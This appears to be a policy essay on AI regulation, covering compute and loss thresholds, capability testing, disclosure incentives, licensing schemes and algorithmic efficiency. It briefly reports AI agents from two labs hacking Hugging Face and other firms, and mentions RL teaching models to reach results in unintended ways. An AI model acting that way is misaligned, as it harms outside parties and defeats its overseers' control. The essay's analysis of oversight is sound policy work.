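A company that reached a cap on pretraining loss could still improve its models through RL, which may teach a model to get results in ways its developer did not intend. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap. If Ivanov's result holds for the leading companies, the cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

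The company could also keep looking for better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues call these unused methods an overhang. Rivals could steal them, and the company could catch up very quickly if the limit were lifted. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer a rule that also restricted research on training methods.

They still support the proposal, although it is incomplete, as long as a reasonable third party decides disputed cases. They argue that any delay would give safety work more time, and that companies could add further limits once a standard existed. Kaplan would combine several measures from the start, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Both positions treat loss as one measure among several, which is consistent with Pachocki's wording.

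### What compute and loss reveal together

A regulator could ask for a loss figure without limiting anything. Four developers in the earlier example each chose 1 unit of compute, although their efficiencies were 0.25, 1, 4 and 16. With the same exponent of 0.05, their losses would be 1.07, 1.00, 0.93 and 0.87 times the loss of the reference method, so honest loss reports would tell them apart. In general, the regulator can calculate efficiency as

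A = (a/L)^(1/α) / C

where a is the loss of the reference method at 1 unit of compute and α is the exponent. Since each developer chose its compute according to C* = v²A/4, the regulator could then work out the commercial value v as well. Two reports would reveal two private facts.

The regulator would have to estimate a and α, perhaps from open models with known compute, and small errors in loss would become large errors in efficiency. A loss reported as 0.76 could be anything from 0.755 to 0.765, and with α at 0.05, effective compute would differ by about 30% across that range. Comparing successive models from one company would avoid some of these problems. If a company's compute tripled and its loss fell by 10%, then with the same α its effective compute would have risen about 8.2-fold, so its efficiency must have risen about 2.7-fold.

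A regulator could also use loss to find strong models below a compute threshold. If a developer reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a loss as low as the leading companies', officials would know that its pretraining was unusually efficient and could test the model. Officials would have learned more from Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP if it had included a loss with each compute figure. A developer knows the loss by the end of pretraining, so it could report it before RL had finished.

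Later training adds a third private fact, so reporting compute and loss together still doesn't reveal what the finished model can do. Suppose RL and other later training multiply effective compute by a factor R that only the developer knows, and for simplicity that this training costs nothing. Revenue is now v√(ARC), and the best choice of compute is v²AR/4. Suppose two developers both have A = 1, but the first has v = 2 and R = 1, while the second has v = 1 and R = 4. Both train with 1 unit of compute and report the same loss, but the second developer's finished model has four times the effective compute of the first's.

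A menu of rules would still not separate them, even with loss limits, because both earn 2√C from C units of compute and would reach the same loss with it. A regulator could tell the two finished models apart only by measuring something that later training changes.

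## The case for testing capability or regulating the whole company

A test of a finished model reflects everything its developer did in training, including the later stages that compute and loss figures miss. A government could also regulate the companies that build models instead of trying to classify the models themselves. Supporters of both approaches think training compute is too poor a guide to capability for the law to rely on.

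### What a charge on capability would change

In the earlier model, a developer with commercial value v and efficiency A makes a profit of v√(AC) − C, and a developer with v = 2 and A = 1 trains with the same 1 unit of compute as one with v = 1 and A = 4. Now suppose the government charges every developer an amount t for each unit of effective compute:

profit = v√(AC) − C − tAC

Each unit of compute now costs the developer 1 + tA in total, so it costs an efficient developer more than an inefficient one. The best choice becomes

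C* = v²A / (4(1 + tA)²)

If t is 0.25, a unit of compute costs 1.25 for the developer with an efficiency of 1 and 2 for the developer with an efficiency of 4. They cut their compute to 0.64 and 0.25 units, and their reports no longer match. The same happens to all four developers that chose 1 unit in the original example:

| Commercial value v | Efficiency A | Effective compute without the charge | Compute with the charge | Effective compute with the charge |
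|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The charge cuts the weakest model's effective compute by about a tenth and the strongest model's by 96%. A charge on compute could not do this, because all four developers gain the same amount from each unit of compute. The same arithmetic applies to hidden differences in later training if A stands for the combined gain from pretraining methods and everything after them.

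Compute reports alone would still mislead a regulator after the charge. A developer with v = 1.6 and A = 4 would also train with 0.64 units, but its model would have an effective compute of 2.56, four times that of the other developer reporting 0.64. However, a government must be able to measure effective compute to levy this charge, so it can find A by dividing effective compute by reported compute, without interpreting anyone's choices. The measurement is the useful part of the scheme, and a charge is only one way to use it.

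Officials could also limit effective compute directly. If two developers both have v = 2 but have efficiencies of 1 and 4, no charge on compute could bring both to an effective compute of 1, but a limit of 1 on effective compute would. The less efficient developer would train with 1 unit of compute and the more efficient one with 0.25, as officials intended. Developers would bunch at this limit, as they may at a compute threshold, but the bunched models would all have the same capability. The regulator could set the limit without learning each developer's v or A.

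Courts could achieve much the same effect as the charge on effective compute, without measuring capability, by making developers pay for the harm their models cause. If expected harm rises in proportion to effective compute, a developer that expects to pay for all of it has the same incentives as under the charge. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have let the state's attorney general seek damages for some very serious harms.

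Liability deters developers less when they expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause, and the worst accidents are the most likely to cost more than a company owns. If developers expected to pay for only a third of the harm, t would fall from 0.25 to about 0.083, and the developer with v = 1 and A = 4 would train a model with an effective compute of 2.25 instead of 1.

### When developers disclose results voluntarily

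Governments might not have to force developers to reveal test results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why sellers tend to disclose checkable evidence about their products. Suppose developers' capability scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay according to the score they expect. A developer can publish its true score or keep quiet, but cannot fake one. If nobody published, customers would expect a score of 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. Customers would then expect 25 from the silent ones, so every developer above 25 would publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

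In practice, sellers often stay silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, treats the reasons as one of its main questions. Robert Verrecchia suggested in 1983 that one reason is that disclosure harms the seller, for example by helping competitors. If publishing makes a developer lose the equivalent of 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent. Customers expect a score of 10 from them, which is also what a developer at 20 would have left after publishing. If the loss is 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent.

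Richarson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* that Verrecchia found sellers disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. Better capability tests could therefore make developers more willing to publish.

Developers have reason to hide high scores from a regulator, though. Suppose a developer's duties rise with the score officials expect, and officials assume that silent developers score highly. The developers with the lowest scores then publish first. If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, everyone below 80 publishes, the top fifth stay silent, and officials treat the silent ones as if they scored 90. This process starts only if officials take silence as a sign of a high score. European law makes that kind of assumption above its compute threshold, where it presumes that a model poses systemic risk until the provider proves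 otherwise. A developer below the threshold that says nothing about its model faces no such presumption.

A company selling a strong model has a commercial reason to publish high scores even if they bring extra duties, and regulators usually see the same announcements as customers. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use lacks that incentive, so regulators cannot count on it to disclose anything.

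Unravelling also breaks down when a developer might have no results to publish. Suppose half of the developers have never tested their models, and officials cannot tell which ones. A developer with a high score can then pass as untested by staying silent. Even if publishing costs nothing, developers whose models score above about 59 stay silent, and officials' best estimate for every silent developer's model is about 59, even for one that scores 100.

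In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan raise a related problem with capability thresholds, which trigger legal duties when a model has particular dangerous abilities. They argue that such thresholds would encourage developers not to investigate those abilities, even though the public depends on developers to do most of the investigating. A duty to test, like the one Europe places on models with systemic risk, prevents developers from using a lack of results as an excuse, but it applies only to models the regulator already covers.

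A regulator may get more information from a less precise test. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a certifier that sells its services to sellers whose quality buyers cannot see. A profit-maximizing certifier lets only some sellers learn their quality, so buyers can't be sure what it means when a seller discloses nothing. A regulator that wants buyers to learn as much as possible prefers a less precise test, because more sellers then get certified. By analogy, a developer that would refuse to publish its exact score on a hacking test might agree to say which of three broad bands the score falls in.

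### Licences that work as bets

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use what developers know without asking them to reveal it. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the developer may earn, depending on how its model does in the regulator's external tests. A good menu keeps out developers that break the rule, because they cannot expect to recover the fee under any licence, and gives every developer that complies at least one licence under which it expects to make money.

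Suppose the rule excludes any model that gives dangerous help in 10% or more of its answers to a set of risky requests, and the fee is 15. A licence allows sales of up to 123 if 20 randomly chosen answers are all safe, and no sales otherwise. A developer whose model fails 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing, so it expects sales of about 15, which only cover the fee. If the model fails 20% of the time, expected sales fall to 1.4. If it fails 1% of the time, it passes the test 82% of the time and expected sales are about 101.

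That last developer would still lose its fee almost one time in five. It could choose a more forgiving licence, worth 44 if all 20 answers are safe, 21 if one is dangerous, and less with each further failure. Its expected earnings would fall to about 40, but a single dangerous answer would no longer lose it the fee. The model that fails 10% of the time would again expect exactly 15. The regulator never has to decide whether a developer is telling the truth, because developers bet on their own models and those that know they would lose do not enter.

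Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if the set of forbidden test behaviours is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, as in the example, where a failure rate of exactly 10% is forbidden. In a convex set, any random mixture of two forbidden behaviours is also forbidden. The set must be convex because a developer that switches at random between two models expects to earn a weighted average of what each would earn. If it cannot expect to recover the fee with either model under any licence, it cannot do so by mixing them.

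Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a law says that a model may succeed on no more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks and no more than 50% of a set of biology tasks. One model scores 80% on hacking and 10% on biology, and another scores 10% and 80%, so neither is allowed. A company that sent each task to one of the two at random would score 45% on both sets and comply, although its users could get the forbidden help by asking repeatedly. Its average scores would be the same as those of a company with a single model that scores 45% on each set. A menu that excludes the two dangerous models must therefore also exclude the harmless one.

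Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator could accept this and ban the mixtures too, which would lose some compliant developers. It could also set one limit on a weighted average of the scores. Averaging causes no mathematical problem, but a 50% limit on the average score across the two sets would allow the model that scores 80% on hacking, because its average is 45%.

The researchers tested a version of the scheme on image classifiers that sort birds into land and water species. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a careless developer could get good results by training a model that mostly recognised the background. The fee was 15, and a licence could pay at most 250. As test results accumulated, the licence of a developer that had trained against this shortcut grew to the maximum, while the careless developer's licence never recovered the fee.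 This shows that the payments work as designed on a fault that the researchers knew about and could describe exactly, but nobody can yet describe dangerous capabilities that precisely.

The scheme also assumes that a developer earns the full amount its licence allows. In the compute model, whether it does depends on v. A compliant developer with few customers might not earn enough to cover the fee, however well its model tested, so hidden commercial value could still keep safe developers out. Unsafe developers gain nothing from this, because their customers can't pay them more than the licence allows. But the scheme does little to constrain a company that uses a model only internally, since it has no sales that require a licence.

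### The limits of tests

Most leading developers already link their own safeguards to capability. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All the policies METR studied for its first edition, in August 2024, used capability thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to write a capability-based approach into law. Under its proposal, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks and update the definition as AI improves.

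Test results come later than compute figures. Nobody can test the finished model until training ends, and by then the developer has spent the money and someone may be able to steal the model. Testers can examine partly trained models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capabilities are hardest to judge during training. Compute figures are therefore still useful for deciding which training runs to prepare for.

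Thorough testing is also expensive. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate a single incident, in which AI agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI, whose conduct was part of the inquiry, paid for them. Economists who study disclosure have long asked whether certifiers report accurately, and the question is harder to dismiss when a certifier depends on the company it examines, though this doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong. California's legislature has since passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028.

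A test can also understate what a model can do, because testers see only the abilities they manage to bring out.

Developers usually set the conditions under which outsiders test their models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had not been able to properly check whether the final version's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had to rely on OpenAI's own account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies make too little use of non-public information, which auditors in older industries routinely see. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

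Some companies have offered more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, laptops and nearly the same permissions as its own risk staff, and to let them publish what they find. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that European law already required much of what Amodei described. Voluntary offers help most with the developers that make them, and the unravelling argument suggests that a regulator most needs to examine the developers that don't.

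### What regulators can now demand

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are not enough to determine whether it is complying with the law. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

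Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and for any level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can make the provider turn off logging so that the company cannot study what the evaluators tried. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

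Officials with access to a model's weights and training code could in principle measure its capability and work out much of the efficiency behind it. The Commission has a small staff for this work, so it has to choose which cases to examine, and compute is still one of its main criteria.

The power also has a gap at the stage when testing would be most useful. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A case against OpenAI and Anthropic now raises the question of how far this exception reaches. The two companies' AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Euronews reported on the inquiry in October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and lawyers were divided over whether the Act covers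 the incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations within weeks, according to Stanciuc (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

American states have no comparable power to test, and their laws rely on what companies disclose. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of California's law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models to check what companies tell it.

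*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly holds back new models without specifying its criteria. If so, developers cannot tell which test results would delay a release, so they have less reason to aim just below a limit but also less reason to share their results.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as whole companies. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say a law could instead count only spending on compute. The duties could range from basic disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants.

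Ball also wrote the Hyperdimensional criticism of compute thresholds, which the paper extends. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often must use proxies, but think model properties are bad ones because AI methods change so fast. Even counting training compute raises awkward questions. If a run fails and restarts from an earlier saved version, should the repeated work count? If a model above the threshold designs a more efficient successor that falls below it, should the law cover the successor? Different states could answer differently, and a developer could exploit whichever answer suited it.

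A law aimed at companies also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, and a rule that applied to every small change would be unworkable. Compute thresholds raise the same problem when a developer repeatedly modifies a model. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at regular intervals on important new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using, and report separately on any major decision in between.

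Some risks do not come from any one model. Spies might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A company might have one model that can work independently for long periods but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Neither would be very dangerous alone, but the company could use them together. It might also run hundreds of small models as a team, each trained with too little compute to reach a threshold.

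Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks largely as whole institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI model is more like a bank's product, since its safety depends on the company continuing to monitor it and fix its weaknesses.

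A company could try to avoid company-wide rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to many smaller developers, in which case company-wide rules would miss much of the danger. Even then, they would want special rules for the leading companies and heavy investment in society's defences.

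A self-regulatory organisation, rather than a government agency, could regulate whole companies. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes one that would write and enforce binding rules for all frontier AI developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, or that the body would stifle companies with rules. It would also need some test to decide which companies had to join.

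Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring a company's other activities under the law. The American state laws partly take this approach by combining that threshold with a revenue test. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue figure in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to answer opposition to the bill, so the figure was a political compromise rather than an estimate of where danger begins.

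### What spending leaves hidden

Spending is easier to define than effective compute, and auditors already check company accounts. But as a guide to capability, spending has the same weakness as compute, because several private facts affect it at once. The four developers in the table all spent 1 and earned 2 before the charge, even though their models' effective compute ranged from 0.25 to 16.

A company's total spending also depends on how many models it trains, which is another private fact. Suppose one company trains four models for separate products, each with v = 1 and A = 1. It spends 0.25 on each, so each has an effective compute of 0.25. Another company spends 1 on a single model with v = 1 and A = 4. The two companies' totals are the same, but the second company's model has 16 times the effective compute of any of the first's.

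Research budgets are even harder to interpret because they include salaries and experiments as well as training runs, and two companies with equal budgets may divide them very differently. A company that spends more on researchers and less on chips may discover better methods and build the stronger model. Companies also pay different prices for chips, and one that designs its own may get more compute for the same money.

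A spending trigger can therefore cover a weaker developer and miss a stronger one. In the basic model, a trigger of 1.5 would cover a developer with v = 4 and A = 0.5, which spends 2 and has effective compute of 1. It would miss the developer with v = 1 and A = 4, which spends 1 and has effective compute of 4.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use spending to decide which companies to question, without claiming that it measures capability. Heim and Koessler similarly use compute to decide which models to test. A compute threshold can miss a rich company's small, efficient models, which a company spending rule would cover, while a spending rule can miss a strong model from a developer with a modest budget. That model might still exceed a compute threshold if the developer put most of its money into one run. How dangerous the second gap is depends on whether a small developer's training methods can be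 enough better than a large one's to make up for its much smaller budget.

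## How fast algorithmic efficiency improves and how far developers differ

Algorithmic efficiency improves across the field from year to year, and it also differs between developers at any one time. Officials can offset the yearly improvement by lowering a compute threshold, but this does not offset the differences between developers. Whether a small developer can build a stronger model than a richer one depends on those differences, as does how much anyone can infer about a model from its training compute.

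Suppose the most efficient developer gets s times as much effective compute from each FLOP as the least efficient one. A model trained with more than s times as much compute as another must then have more effective compute. If the ratio is smaller than s, ranking the two by training compute may put them in the wrong order. A regulator could trust most comparisons if s were 1.5, but if s were 10, it could not be sure which of any two models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP had more effective compute.

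Researchers have published many estimates of the rate but very little on the spread.

### How researchers measure the rate

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and track how little compute anyone needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with the performance of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with one forty-fourth of the compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses that figure as a historical reference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later estimate for image recognition of one doubling every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

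In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted scaling laws with an extra term for better methods, to separate their effect from that of more compute. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, it fell about 22,000-fold.

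This approach has trouble separating the effects of compute and methods, because the models with the best methods also tended to be the largest. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the total gain about tenfold, which would make the halving time about a year.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price customers pay to reach a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year for leading models. After restricting the data to open models, to remove the effect of competition, and allowing for cheaper chips, the paper puts efficiency gains at about threefold a year. That is close to Ho and colleagues' rate, although theirs is for training models and this one is for running them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year.

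*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year. It combines estimates of training compute with scores on a benchmark index and, for each score, fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. This method tracks whichever developer is best at reproducing an existing capability with little compute, and it counts gains from post-training and distillation, whereas Ho and colleagues measured pretraining alone.

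Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since stressed how uncertain all these numbers are. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

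Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain piece by piece. They took a small language model with modern methods, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most single improvements saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the improvements together cut compute only 7.9-fold compared with an older design, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

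Training models of several sizes revealed most of the missing gain. Many language models used a type of network called the LSTM before transformers, the design behind today's models, replaced it. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This happens when two methods have different scaling exponents. Suppose the old method's loss is a × C^(−α) and the new method's is b × C^(−β). The new method then cuts the compute needed by a factor of

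f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

Here C is the compute the old method would use. If α and β are equal, C drops out and the new method cuts compute by the same factor at every size. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, that factor grows as C^0.2, so it becomes ten times larger when C is 100,000 times larger.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold. A better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which developers adopted after 2022, adds another 3.7-fold, and this gain also grows with scale. The total gain they could reconstruct is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

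The 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters. Their tests also left out improvements in data and everything after 2023. But other experiments on small models also show slower progress than Ho and colleagues found. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, using the published methods and data of successive years from 2019 to 2025. The savings they measured multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

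The earlier examples treated efficiency A as a fixed property of each developer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this model is wrong because progress has favoured large runs. It considers an extreme alternative in which better methods help only developers with enough compute to use them. A small developer could then read every paper the leading companies publish and gain little, which would support watching the largest spenders.

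Scale also affects how far officials should lower a threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so its efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If it had used its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, its 2025 methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

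A regulator setting a threshold needs to know how much compute the new methods would use to match the old model. If the same curve extends downwards, they would use about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP in Davidson's example, only a 2.1-fold reduction. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from the calculation that gives 3.3. A government that cut its threshold tenfold a year because of those rumours would probably be moving too fast.

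The choice of reference method matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but they remain about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout. If a law lowered a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in line with these models' algorithmic progress, the threshold after 38 months would be 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP measured against the LSTM and still 10^26 measured against the transformer.

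### The acceleration at Anthropic

These rates come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

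According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

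Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend seen with Claude Mythos. This rules out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, which the released models alone could suggest. OpenAI may be speeding up too, since Cotra and Denain found its pretraining loss falling about seven times faster in 2026.

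In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much faster efficiency is improving. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Effective compute grows through both training compute and efficiency. If the two contributed equally to past growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency has to grow three times as fast as before for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If efficiency contributed two-thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. If effective compute grows only 1.4 times as fast, METR's lower figure, efficiency has to grow 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

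METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the share is below half. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and Tadepalli counts the effect of that extra compute separately. California's compute count leaves out such experiments, so a company can spend heavily on them to improve its methods without bringing any model closer to the threshold of 10^26 operations.

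The public cannot check Cotra's conversion against Anthropic's own efficiency data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

### What has happened to a threshold set in October 2023

Executive Order 14110 set the American figure of 10^26 in October 2023, 38 months before December 2026. If efficiency doubles every D months, the compute that a developer needs today to match what 10^26 FLOP could achieve then is

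10^26 / 2^(38/D)

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Doubling time | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
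| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues' rate to October 2025, then Cotra's estimate for Anthropic | 2.8-fold, then 13- to 23-fold | 8 months, then 2.7 to 3.2 | 3.3 to 6.0 × 10^23 |

With algorithmic efficiency doubling every 8 months, the compute needed fell below the European threshold of 10^25 operations in January 2026. By Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 3.7 × 10^24 would cost about $2.6 million, even if chips got no cheaper. To keep up, officials would have had to cut the threshold almost threefold every year.

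They would also have had to choose a rate. The two ends of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval alone give estimates from 5.2 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a 30-fold range. At 60-fold a year, the top of MIRI's range, the estimate would be 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 chip could complete in under six days at half its peak speed. Nobody has trained a model nearly that good with so little compute, so that rate cannot have held for three years.

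The last row of the table shows how far erosion could have gone at Anthropic, assuming the company improved at Ho and colleagues' rate before October 2025. The row probably overstates the erosion, because gains measured on a company's largest runs would be smaller in a run of 10^23 or 10^24. Even so, the result is only a few times the 10^23 at which the European Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

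Early writers on compute rules expected much of this. The Center for a New American Security's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight to nine months. Taking cheaper chips into account, it projected that the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, and it recommended combining compute rules with rules on the models themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the end point, when one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model and governments can no longer use compute to control it.

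### Comparing developers at the same moment

To estimate how much developers differ in algorithmic efficiency, a researcher needs to know the training compute of models from different developers with similar capability and release dates. Few developers publish enough for this, but Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and the best-known comparison is between their models. The capability scores below are from Epoch AI's index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

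| Model | Date of the version tested | Score | Range of error | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 127.7 | 114.7–131.0 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 137.2 | 131.4–139.3 | not published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 136.5 | 131.6–139.2 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from the usual calculation, six times parameters times tokens. DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion parameters in use for each token, out of 671 billion in total. DeepSeek used about a twelfth of Meta's compute, but its model scored higher, and the error ranges of the two scores do not overlap.

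Part of that gap reflects general progress over time, because DeepSeek's model came eight months after Meta's. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, eight months of progress halves the compute needed, which leaves a gap of about sixfold between the developers. Compute estimates based on a model's parameters can differ twofold from those based on the chips used, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 12. Gundlach and colleagues count a mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek used and Meta did not, as about a twofold gain in efficiency. The rest could come from data, other methods or post-training, which DeepSeek improved between the model's first release in December 2024 and the version that Epoch AI scored.

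This is one pair of models, and people discuss it because the difference is unusually large, so it does not show the typical spread. But it does show that two well-funded developers can differ by a factor of several, even after allowing for time. If developers differed by as much as a factor of six, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have more effective compute than one trained with 10^26.

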